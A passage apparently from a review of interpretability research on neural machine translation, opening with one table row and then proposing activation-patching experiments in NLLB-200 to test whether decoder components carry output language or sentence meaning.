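| A model can learn to translate without a part that a trained model needs | Feed-forward layers in the decoder | No comparable test |

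The fifth finding matters most for Qu and Watanabe's claim about meaning, and activation patching could test it in an encoder-decoder. In NLLB-200, one could translate the same Spanish sentence into German and into Dutch, copy one decoder part's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the output language changes. Keeping the target language fixed and changing the Spanish sentence would test whether that part carries the sentence's meaning, which the damaged examples in *Translation Heads* do not test. One could run this second comparison on feed-forward layers as well as attention heads.
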